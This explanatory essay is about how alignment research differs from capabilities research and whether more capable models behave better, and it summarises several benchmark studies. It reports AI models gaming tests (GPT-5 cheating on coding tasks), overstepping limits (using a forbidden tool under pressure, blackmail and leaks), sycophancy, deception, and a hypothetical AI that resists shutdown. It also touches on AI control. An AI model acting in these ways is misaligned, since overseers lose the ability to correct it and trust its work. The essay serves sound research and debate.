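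One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes AI more useful to a person or company, alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research, but a very small part. Faster chips and better training algorithms also make AI more useful, and neither is about what an AI is trying to do.

The same reply argued that pursuing usefulness would not lead companies to solve all of alignment. Suppose future AGI learns somewhat like a human brain, from built-in drives that its programmers choose. Nobody knows which drives would make it honest and kind, and a company would not need them. Some people with no compassion are very competent, and similar AGI would be profitable for as long as its owners could control it.

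The questioner was not convinced about the chips, since GPT-4 gives users more of what they want than GPT-3 did, mainly because it had more compute. The respondent then suggested avoiding problems that companies will almost certainly solve anyway and looking for important ones that remain. This test is sensible for choosing a project, but it requires forecasting what companies will do, and it doesn't settle whether the project is alignment or capabilities research.

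A LessWrong reader thought the line was perfectly sharp if alignment means only methods that keep working once AI is far more capable than people and their institutions. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go better than anyone, has no representation of the fact that it runs on a computer someone could switch off, so it threatens nobody. Making it win more games therefore has nothing to do with alignment in this strict sense. But nobody can test a method on systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can say which current methods qualify. Asked about RLHF and similar techniques, the reader could only cite Yudkowsky's opinion that all the ones Yudkowsky knew of would eventually stop working. If Yudkowsky is right, none of those techniques counts as alignment under this definition.

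### Measuring safety and capability together

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed measuring a project's effects instead of arguing about its label. They write about AI safety as a whole and use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the effect of greater intelligence on safety as mixed. A smarter model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it has bad aims or a malicious user. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. So when a method raises both a safety score and general capability, it is unclear whether the total risk has fallen. They call the gain in capability a "capabilities externality", borrowing the economists' word for a transaction's side effect on other people.

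They illustrate this with three models. Model A is the starting point, Model B scores higher than A on safety but is no more capable, and Model C scores higher than A on both safety and capability. The numbers below are invented, based on the assumption that models ordinarily gain one point of safety for each point of capability.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety expected at that capability | Difference |
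|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

C has the best safety score, but it is no safer than any other model of its ability, and the extra ability might do harm. A paper that reported only safety would still make C look like the biggest advance. Only B improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the balance between safety and capabilities. They want safety research to achieve more than ordinary progress would have.

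Their real example is anomaly detection, recognizing inputs unlike those a model learned from so that a person or backup system can take over. A common score for this is the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random ordinary input. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score for a range of image classifiers against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies. One method, like model C, improved detection only as much as its gain in accuracy would predict. Another, like model B, raised detection well above the trend without a substantial gain in accuracy. The trend also suggests that better classifiers alone would not be enough, because the predicted detection score is only about 88% even at 100% accuracy.

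Some safety goals have one part that improves the balance between safety and capabilities and another that doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence is well calibrated despite its many errors. A model is honest if its outputs match its internal beliefs. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They are wary of training models on people's preferences between answers, as RLHF does, because people prefer smarter models.

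Hendrycks and Mazeika advise that a safety paper report a method's effect on both its safety goal and some indicator of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Cautious researchers can also look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged. The instruction that cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% meets this standard, since it made no significant difference to scores on solvable problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped with a study of safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as progress on safety, which checked many safety benchmarks against general capability.

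### Objections to the balance test

Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study the safety problems of stronger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build stronger models. The second point has held up better than the first. Other people did build the stronger models, but the intrusions of 2026 exposed problems that nobody could have studied on the models of 2022.

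Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that a well-meaning company should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think that extra money for safety research might reduce risk more. Another worry is that safety work will make people overconfident and lead companies to release models too early. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that the field should watch for this, but they consider too little safety work the more pressing problem because many companies had no safety team in 2022.

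Another objection concerns how much weight to give capabilities externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a ratio can rank projects badly. Suppose that one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another takes the same effort and yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The smaller project has an infinitely good ratio. But if each unit of capability does as much harm as *x* units of safety do good, a project's value is

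*V* = Δ*S* − *x*Δ*C*

where Δ*S* is the gain in safety and Δ*C* the gain in capability. The smaller project is worth 1 and the larger one 10 − *x*, so the larger one is better whenever *x* is below 9. People who think that safety work speeds up AI only slightly put *x* quite low, and they consider it a serious mistake to give up useful safety research for such a small delay.

Defenders of the stricter rule reply that researchers are bad at judging such trade-offs, because competition and wishful thinking lead them to overrate the safety benefit of work they already wanted to do. They add that a rule against measurable capability gains is harder to bend. This is a good reason to adopt the rule as a default, but a weaker reason to reject a project whose safety benefit is very large and well measured.

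The two measurements also miss commercial effects. Customers hesitate to use AI that breaks in unusual situations or confidently states falsehoods, so a more robust or honest model may sell better even if its general capability is the same. Those sales then attract investment in larger models. Defenders of the test think this effect is very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

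### Capabilities that alignment research needs

Hendrycks and Mazeika drew general capability as a single axis. Some researchers would rather deliberately speed up the particular capabilities that AI systems would need to help with alignment research. Philosophical reasoning is the usual example. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a late-2026 post, criticizes this strategy because safety research and AI research are held back by many of the same missing capabilities. AI systems are poor at messy conceptual problems and unreliable on tasks with no known answer, and a technique that fixed either weakness would probably also help companies build stronger AI. As a precedent, the post cites asking a model to think step by step, which began as a trick for getting better answers and led to new training techniques.

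A reply to the post argues that skills can be narrower than this. One of the few living speakers of Ainu could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them better at it in English. Moral philosophy might be separable from AI research in a similar way. The reply also argues that companies already work so hard on AI research skills that a few outsiders could add little. It argues that dangerous skills companies are not trying to train, such as finding flaws in the measures that keep an AI under control, are a greater concern.

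Researchers could partly settle the dispute by training a model on philosophy and measuring whether it got better at AI research. If it improved only slightly, that would support the reply for training data, but companies could still copy a general training technique and use it for other skills.

### Ngo's grid

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives three reasons in *Defining alignment research* (2024) why a project's impact is not a good basis for classifying it.

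The impact of good research is hard to predict. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be similarly useful in many ways. Interpretability, for example, lets researchers inspect a model but may also let them get more skilled behavior from it. Scalable oversight can catch misbehavior, but developers will probably also use it to produce better training data. The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would miss most of this, because they record what a method does to today's models, not what other people will later build with it.

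Ngo's next reason is that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard, such as Yudkowsky, regard most existing work as useless or harmful. Researchers closer to mainstream machine learning value a wide range of it.

Finally, most machine-learning research is what Ngo calls applications research, which improves performance in a fairly narrow area, such as spotting faulty bottles on a production line, and is unlikely to help much elsewhere. This work is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters to people worried about AGI, so comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading if they ignore it. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 2 work on alignment, 8 on general capabilities and 90 on applications. Counting everyone outside alignment as a capabilities researcher gives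 a ratio of 49 capabilities researchers to 1 alignment researcher, when the relevant ratio is 4 to 1.

Ngo suggests judging research by two features that people can see without forecasting its effects. The first is whether it aims at average or worst-case behavior. Most machine learning tries to improve a model's average performance, but the misbehavior that worries alignment researchers may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model predicts that nobody will notice. He compares this to computer security. In principle any good programmer could write secure software, but in practice it takes different skills and rarely happens unless a team makes it a priority.

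The other feature is whether the research tries to make a system work or to understand it. Ngo divides the work that aims at understanding using a distinction from psychology. Behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner studied how rewards and punishments shape behavior, and thought science could not study internal mental states. Cognitivists thought nobody could explain behavior as flexible as human language without referring to those states. Ngo thinks most machine-learning researchers are still behaviorists about AI, because they study how training data affects what a model does. He favors research on what happens inside the model, since people cannot simply infer its motives from its behavior.

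Putting the two features together gives a grid, with Ngo's example of each type of research.

| Behavior it targets | Engineering | Behaviorist science | Cognitivist science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average case** | Scaling | Optimization science | Concept-based interpretability |
| **Pessimistic case** | RLHF | Scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| **Worst case** | Adversarial robustness | AI control | Agent foundations |

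Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Optimization science studies how training algorithms find good parameters. AI control studies how to prevent harm even if an AI is misaligned. Concept-based interpretability looks for human concepts inside a network, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps of its computation. Agent foundations, which was MIRI's speciality, is the theory of what it means for something to have beliefs and goals.

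Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. The Chinchilla experiments belong near the top left because Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the lowest average error for a given amount of compute and did not need to know how the model represented anything. Anthropic's adjustment of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during an audit belongs near the bottom right because the researchers worked on the model's internals to look for misbehavior that it might not show in a test.

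The middle of the grid is less informative. Adversarial robustness, scalable oversight and concept-based interpretability are all two steps from scaling and two from agent foundations, if each move down or to the right counts as one step. Ngo admits that the placements are subjective. For example, he classes adversarial robustness as engineering because the best defenses are still fairly crude, even though there is a lot of rigorous science on it.

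The grid also differs from Christiano's definition of alignment, which excludes measures that contain an AI without changing its motives. Ngo puts AI control, which consists of such measures, next to agent foundations. His spectrum therefore describes a style of research that he thinks will help prevent disaster, and some of that research does not make any system more aligned.

### Further axes, and the researcher's own goal

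A review posted under Ngo's post agreed with its general direction but proposed different axes. It would replace "cognitivist" with "gears-level", meaning that the research explains the mechanism behind a result. Work on a model's internals can still be superficial if it only reports that changing some setting improves the score. The review would also replace the worst case with robustness. Fragile methods are good enough when people can fix a system after each failure, but robust ones are necessary when even one failure would be unacceptable. Using robustness avoids the need to specify which situations an "average" covers, and it takes into account rare failures that have a systematic cause.

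The reviewer adds two more axes, precision and whether the research studies people as well as AI. Studying people matters because they are often confused about what they want, and researchers can't align a system to preferences that nobody understands. Precision alone is not enough. Scaling laws, for example, predict a model's error to several decimal places without explaining the mechanism behind it. The reviewer admits that explanatory and robust research can help capabilities too, but thinks superficial, fragile research is often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough for alignment.

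Another reader preferred a simpler rule, which counts research as alignment research if its main goal is to find out how to make AI aligned, and as capabilities research if its main goal is to make AI more capable. This rule is close to how most people use the terms, and researchers usually know their own goals much better than they know the long-term effects of their work.

Ngo objected that many good interpretability researchers mainly want to know how neural networks work. Someone could read every paper by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and still not know whether this rule made Olah an alignment researcher. The rule might also count people who build frontier models at Anthropic as alignment researchers, if they do it so that others can study the models. He also feared that funders would start rewarding people for professing the right motives. The reader replied that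 pure curiosity about neural networks is basic science and belongs to neither category, and that funders should judge proposals by their usefulness, not the applicant's motives. With that concession, the rule works as advice to researchers about what to aim for, but funders need another test.

### Two communities with different concepts

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo traces part of the confusion to a difference in ontology, the set of basic concepts a community thinks with. In classic machine learning, designers gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language did not fit. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, did not fit either. Language models made both ideas hard to avoid, but Ngo thinks machine-learning researchers have added them without working out how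 they fit with their other concepts. He expects that most would give confused answers if asked why a model follows instructions.

He thinks alignment researchers also harmed their own thinking by translating it into the terms of machine learning. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", which suggests that there is a correct way to generalize and the model missed it. The CoinRun experiments support his point. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agent's choice was wrong only relative to what its designers intended. The term is still useful for describing failures from the designers' point of view, which is how Langosco and colleagues used it.

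Ngo now includes "alignment research" in a list of concepts he considers too vague or confused for clear thinking about AGI. One critic answered that researchers can do useful experiments before they agree on what alignment means, and another feared that dividing people into camps would polarize them. Experiments like those on CoinRun support the first reply, because researchers didn't need a general definition of alignment to see that the agent had run past the coin.

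### Critch's objection

All these proposals try to identify technical work that is good for safety. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no technical field is inherently good for safety. In his view, whether an advance makes humanity safer, even an advance in alignment, depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

Critch's simplest example is obedience. An AI that does exactly what its user intends is aligned in Christiano's sense, and the user can ask it to help build an unsafe AGI. Critch notes that this once sounded like science fiction, but programmers now routinely use coding assistants to build AI. Truthful AI can answer the same user's questions, and interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, which may speed up their work.

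Critch therefore separates two distinctions that people often merge. One is between technical safety and technical capability, and the other is between making humanity safer and bringing AGI closer. He thinks advances in alignment almost always bring AGI closer, because companies immediately use more obedient systems in their products and their own development work. But he also thinks an earlier AGI could sometimes be safer, for instance if it prevented a compute overhang. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the release helped the public understand what was coming.

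He offers no simple test to replace the old one. He says researchers have to think through how companies, governments and other people will use their results. He also warns them to be suspicious of vague words, because a movement can hold a large alliance together by letting each member understand "safety" or "alignment" differently.

Critch is right that an aligned system can serve a bad purpose, and none of the technical measures above would detect this. But even if alignment advances almost always speed up AI, as he claims, the speedup may be small enough to accept in exchange for a large reduction in risk. His advice is also hard to follow. Predicting how a society will use an idea is harder than measuring a benchmark, and it makes it even easier for researchers to persuade themselves that their favorite project will do good.

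### One project under each proposal

The proposals differ most clearly when applied to the same piece of work. One example is work by Zhong and colleagues, who gave coding agents the option to stop and call for a human. This sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating.

| Proposal | What decides the label | The option to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capability means usefulness | Whether customers would want it | Both, since alignment is part of capability |
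| Strict alignment | Whether it still works on AI far beyond human ability | Unknown |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Measured effects on safety and capability | Safety, if agents still solve as many ordinary problems |
| Ngo's grid | The failures it targets and whether it explains them | Engineering for the pessimistic case, near RLHF |
| The researcher's goal | What the work is meant to achieve | Alignment, if the aim is to stop cheating |
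| Critch | Who will use it and for what | No fixed answer |

The condition about ordinary problems matters because an agent that stopped at every difficulty would never cheat but wouldn't finish anything either. If the agent meets that condition, Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the option as a clear improvement in safety. On Ngo's grid, the same option is only one step from the capabilities corner, because it changes the agent's behavior without explaining why the agent cheats. The benchmark that measured the cheating would be closer to behaviorist science.

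If work is classified by the researcher's goal, identical software can get two labels. The option would be product development if a product team added it because customers were complaining about deleted tests, but alignment research if a safety team added it to study cheating. The strict definition doesn't settle which label applies, because a much more capable agent with bad aims could choose not to call anyone. Critch would ask where companies would use the agents. If the option let them leave coding agents to work unattended on the next frontier model, it might bring AGI closer even though each agent behaved better.

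The researcher's goal is probably the most practical test for Irving's pause, because a company already knows why it set up each of its teams. A scientific journal could hardly use that test, since reviewers see a paper's results but not the researcher's motives. The two measurements are more useful for journals. A government could not use either test to learn how the option affects when AGI arrives.

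## Whether more capable models are also better aligned

These disputes over labels would matter much less if alignment improved automatically as models became more capable. Companies already have strong reasons to make their models more capable, so they would get aligned models without trying. If alignment lags behind or declines, someone has to work on it separately, and the amount and timing of that work matter.

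Whether more capable models are also better aligned is an open question only under Christiano's definition of alignment, which excludes skill. Many of the tests researchers use measure a mixture of intent and skill.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capability carries over to new domains but alignment does not. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without being specifically trained in its most impressive skills. He calls this jump the sharp left turn and predicts that when it happens, the alignment the AI showed in training will turn out to be shallow.

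His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these helped them pass on their genes, at a time when nobody could reason about genes. People now understand genetic fitness, but they still use contraception and eat for pleasure. Human intelligence got people to the moon, even though selection had never favored good rocket engineers. But it did not make people adopt the "goal" of the process that produced them.

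Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans, just as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic. He compares good reasoning to a well that a system can slide into from many starting points. But good reasoning can serve any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, and Soares adds that he sees no similar well in training that pulls an AI's goals toward what its developers want.

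Greater capability may also undo some of the alignment training. An AI can achieve almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so an AI that is better at predicting consequences is more likely to notice that accepting shutdown would hinder its goals.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact. It answers moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still doesn't persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, because accurate beliefs help with everything. But it stops accepting shutdown and deceives the staff if that is useful. The CoinRun agent showed the same pattern on a very small scale when it kept its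 skill at dodging enemies but ignored the coin.

The theory predicts that models will do better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this will create a false sense of security. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but Soares sees no reason to think that a much smarter chimpanzee would be more willing than a much smarter squirrel to give up hunger for the sake of its genes. He admits that skeptics may therefore see little to change their minds until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his own mind, and that AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too.

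Evolution is a single case, and no one was guiding it. AI developers can anticipate problems and change the training, whereas nothing in natural selection could adjust for contraception in advance. Soares grants that this gives developers a better chance. His point that good reasoning does not guarantee good goals holds without the evolutionary example, but training might still produce good goals in practice.

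*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an online post, reaches a similar conclusion from how neural networks learn. Training favors simple solutions, which partly explains why a network that acts intelligently in training usually does so elsewhere. According to the post, this preference does much less to make aligned behavior carry over, and the main obstacle is not that models will misunderstand what their supervisors want.

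A model could understand questions perfectly and still give false answers. Suppose that human raters prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth on 5% of questions. A model that always tells the truth gets their approval 95% of the time, while one that says whatever the raters will approve of can reach 100%. Both rules are simple, but the second takes more skill to follow, so a more capable model is better able to learn it.

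### Millidge's case for the reverse

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote that he had found Soares's kind of argument plausible until he thought about it in depth. He concluded that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them, so the ability to judge them should generalize further. A patient can tell whether a drug has stopped the pain without being able to invent the drug. Similarly, an AI should learn what it means to run a company honestly long before it knows enough to run one.

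Part of Millidge's evidence is that the reward models that score a language model's answers in RLHF are often much smaller than the language model and easier to train. People who accept the argument add that values are easier to learn from data than most skills, because human writing is full of praise and blame. A model needs far less text to learn that theft is wrong than to learn how to design a microchip.

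This is a good argument that capable models will know what people want, and it fits how well language models answer moral questions. Soares also expects this, but he doubts that the AI will act on the knowledge. A reward model is weak evidence about that because it only scores answers, and a different model does the acting. Training links the two models only through the answers that the reward model scores.

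*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of both arguments, reconciles them partly by considering how much autonomy the AI has. If people review an AI's work closely, their judgment can keep correcting it, and it helps that judging work is easier than doing it. If an AI learns and acts by itself for long periods, it may find options that nobody has judged, and Soares's worry becomes more serious. On this account, a model that is well aligned as a chatbot could be badly aligned as an agent that works alone for days. The reviewer is mostly pessimistic but offers some suggestions that might work.

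Both arguments are mainly about systems more capable than those available when Soares and Millidge wrote. Tests of existing models can show whether alignment has risen with capability so far, but not which argument is right.

### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether models that do better on capability benchmarks also do better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a company can train a larger model and call its higher safety scores progress on safety.

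The team first made two tables, one for 26 models fine-tuned for chat and another for 27 base models, which had only gone through pretraining. Each table had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The team rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

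They then reduced each row to a single capability score. To do this they used the first principal component, the set of weights on the benchmarks that spreads the models out as much as possible. Model *i*'s score is

*C*ᵢ = Σ *B*ᵢⱼ × *w*ⱼ

where *B*ᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on benchmark *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model equally far above average on one and below it on the other would score 0.

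This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so models good at one kind of task were mostly good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Finally, the researchers compared the capability scores with each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which considers only the order of the models. If there are *n* models and no ties,

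ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The models and scores in this table are invented, with ranks in brackets and 1 as the lowest.

| Invented model | Capability score | Moral knowledge | Resistance to flattering users |
|---|---|---|---|
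| A | −4.0 (1) | 41 (1) | 80 (5) |
| B | −1.0 (2) | 55 (3) | 71 (3) |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 52 (2) | 75 (4) |
| D | 2.0 (4) | 70 (4) | 50 (1) |
| E | 4.0 (5) | 78 (5) | 60 (2) |

On moral knowledge, only B and C are out of order, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. On resistance to flattery, the squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.80. Only the order of the scores affects ρ, so it would still be 0.90 for moral knowledge if all five scores lay between 77 and 78 in the same order.

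Ren and colleagues reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and reported the correlations as percentages. These are their results for the chat models on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Whether answers in conversation match human preferences | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
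| TruthfulQA | Whether it avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Whether it avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Whether it avoids repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The top three correlations are very high. A typical capability benchmark would have a correlation of about 84% with the capability score, since the score captures 70.8% of the variation and the square root of 0.708 is 0.84. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA hardly differ from ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with about half of the safety benchmarks they examined, including two sets of difficult questions that researchers use to test scalable oversight.

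A high correlation may mean that more capable models really are safer in that respect, or that the benchmark actually measures skill. The second is at least part of the explanation for MT-Bench. The benchmark rewards answers that people prefer, and people prefer correct and well-written answers, so a model can improve its score without any change in its goals.

How closely calibration tracks accuracy depends on how calibration is measured. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a model that is right with probability *p*. Suppose one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is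 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the other. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model gets a better score even though the two are equally well calibrated.

### Knowing what is right and tending to do it

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. The results fit the idea that more capable models know more about morality but are no more inclined to act on it. They also fit both Millidge's argument, which predicts the greater moral knowledge, and Soares's, which allows for a gap between knowledge and conduct.

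Ren and colleagues suggested this contrast themselves, then warned that such intuitive distinctions "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without measurements. Their other results support the warning, since few people would have predicted them from a description of the tests. On BBQ, a bias benchmark, the correlation with capability was −37.3% for ambiguous questions and 76.8% for versions with the ambiguity removed. Two kinds of test for resistance to hostile input differed just as sharply. The correlation was 81.5% for an older benchmark of tricky sentences and ranged from −28% to −43% for three sets of jailbreaks.

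The contrast is also based on only three benchmarks, and MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so the correlation of −49.9% comes from ranking models whose scores were mostly close together. The sycophancy result is more robust. The correlation among base models, which had not been through RLHF, was −65.6%, almost the same as among chat models, so RLHF does not seem to explain the trend, even though human feedback contributes to sycophancy.

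*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge and conduct in the same situations. Each model received a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions prohibited the dangerous tool and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the error was not its fault. The model then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, for example about a deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement. The benchmark has 979 such scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure.

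When asked, the models told the researchers more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the dangerous tool. Under pressure they used it in 46.9% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without pressure the average was 18.6%. Giving the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the instructions still described the harm.

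This is much better evidence of a gap between knowledge and behavior than a comparison of ETHICS with MACHIAVELLI, because the same models faced the same choice. The setup was severe, since a model could finish the task only by breaking the rule, but it could also refuse to continue, and some models often did.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared how models behaved under pressure with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation across 12 models was only about 0.10. They describe it in one place as a correlation with safety and in another as one with misbehavior, so its direction is unclear. This matters little because, with 12 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant.

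### Results from 2026

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that computer-using agents that were better at following instructions were generally safer. It tested 13 agents on long tasks with simulated tools. Some instructions were innocent but vague, and others were attempts to steer the agent into doing harm. An AI judge examined every step, and an agent passed a case only if it had acted safely throughout. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, passed 59% of the innocent cases and 96% of the hostile ones, while the smallest Llama model passed 4% and 3%.

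Part of this relationship comes from what the benchmark counts as a failure. Its nine types of risk include doing subtasks in the wrong order and wasting resources through inefficient planning. Those are failures of skill by Christiano's definition, so a more capable agent should make fewer of them whatever its intentions. But capability did not help with everything. When an instruction left out important details, agents were supposed to ask instead of guessing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only 6% of those cases, and GPT-5.1 did best with 26%.

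GPT-5 passed 31% of the hostile cases, while GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released three months later, passed 82%. General capability seems unlikely to have risen enough in three months to account for this difference, so a change in safety training is a more natural explanation.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) is an audit that looked more directly at misbehavior. It measured capability by averaging each model's scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each model also made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Among 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between capability and good conduct was −0.45, so the more capable models tended to behave worse.

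The researchers then added 19 models. The correlation was −0.16 for all 40 models and 0.07 for the new ones alone. The data are too noisy to show that the link between capability and misconduct disappeared in the newer models, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78 and so includes zero. The interval for the original result also includes zero, so capability and misconduct may not have been correlated in the original models.

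Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. This is a good reason to be cautious about results from the 12 models in PropensityBench and the 13 in LPS-Bench.

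A less fragile result is that, among 20 of the original models, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The gap between these correlations remained when the researchers left out any one model or any one developer. So among these models, the more capable ones tended to do better at ordinary work but not to behave better. The researchers did not repeat the customer-service test on the newer models.

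Conduct seemed to depend heavily on the developer. Among models with similar capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The correlation between capability and good conduct was 0.71 among Anthropic's models and 0.59 among OpenAI's, but −0.90 among Qwen models and −1.00 among Mistral's. Each correlation comes from only four to eight models, so the exact values mean little. Still, the large differences between similarly capable models suggest that capability alone does not determine conduct.

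In *HearsayBench* (October 2026), Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues found that safety gains can stall while other skills improve. They wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as refugees without papers, and had an AI judge score 15 models' advice from 1 to 5. The four weakest models gave the least safe advice, averaging around 2. Progress was uneven among the better models. Claude Opus 4.8's advice was 24% more workable than Claude Sonnet 4.6's but scored slightly lower on safety (2.86 compared with 2.95). GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on both, though most of its safety gain was in avoiding physical harm rather than social harm, such as punishment by the user's family. Dangerous advice can be an honest mistake, so these scores are better evidence of the models' judgment than of their intentions.

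### The effect of safety training

None of these correlations can show how capability affects alignment on its own, because developers also train their models to be safe. Companies with the money to train the most capable models can usually afford more safety training, and their methods improve over time. To see how misleading the correlations can be, suppose that a model's alignment score starts at 50, falls by a quarter of a point for every point of capability, and rises by one point for every unit of safety training.

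| Model | Capability | Safety training | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 60 | 20 | 55 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 30 | 60 |

The rank correlation between capability and alignment is 1, the highest possible, even though increases in capability make alignment worse. Someone who saw only those two columns might decide to cut the safety training. If the company kept raising capability by 20 points a year but added no more safety training, alignment would fall by 5 points a year.

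The same problem can hide a benefit of capability. If less careful companies caught up in capability without doing as much safety training, the correlation between capability and alignment would fall even if greater capability were making every model better aligned.

Base models partly avoid this problem because they have not been through the fine-tuning that developers use to make a model safe. Sycophancy rose with capability among base models, so this is some of the best evidence that at least one kind of misbehavior can get worse without fine-tuning. But developers also choose what goes into pretraining, and base models are hard to test as agents because they have not been trained to follow instructions.

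A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, fine-tune them identically, and test how they behave when they could gain from misconduct. Researchers can also hold the model fixed and vary the safety training, as in *Teaching Claude Why*, where a small amount of extra training nearly eliminated blackmail and sabotage in the test scenarios. Such results show that alignment can change a great deal while the underlying model stays the same, but they do not show how a much more capable model would behave after the same training.

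### Single models and future ones

Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of these problems, since the company's methods change less from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved in September 2026, is a counterexample to the idea that alignment always rises with capability. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarized, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

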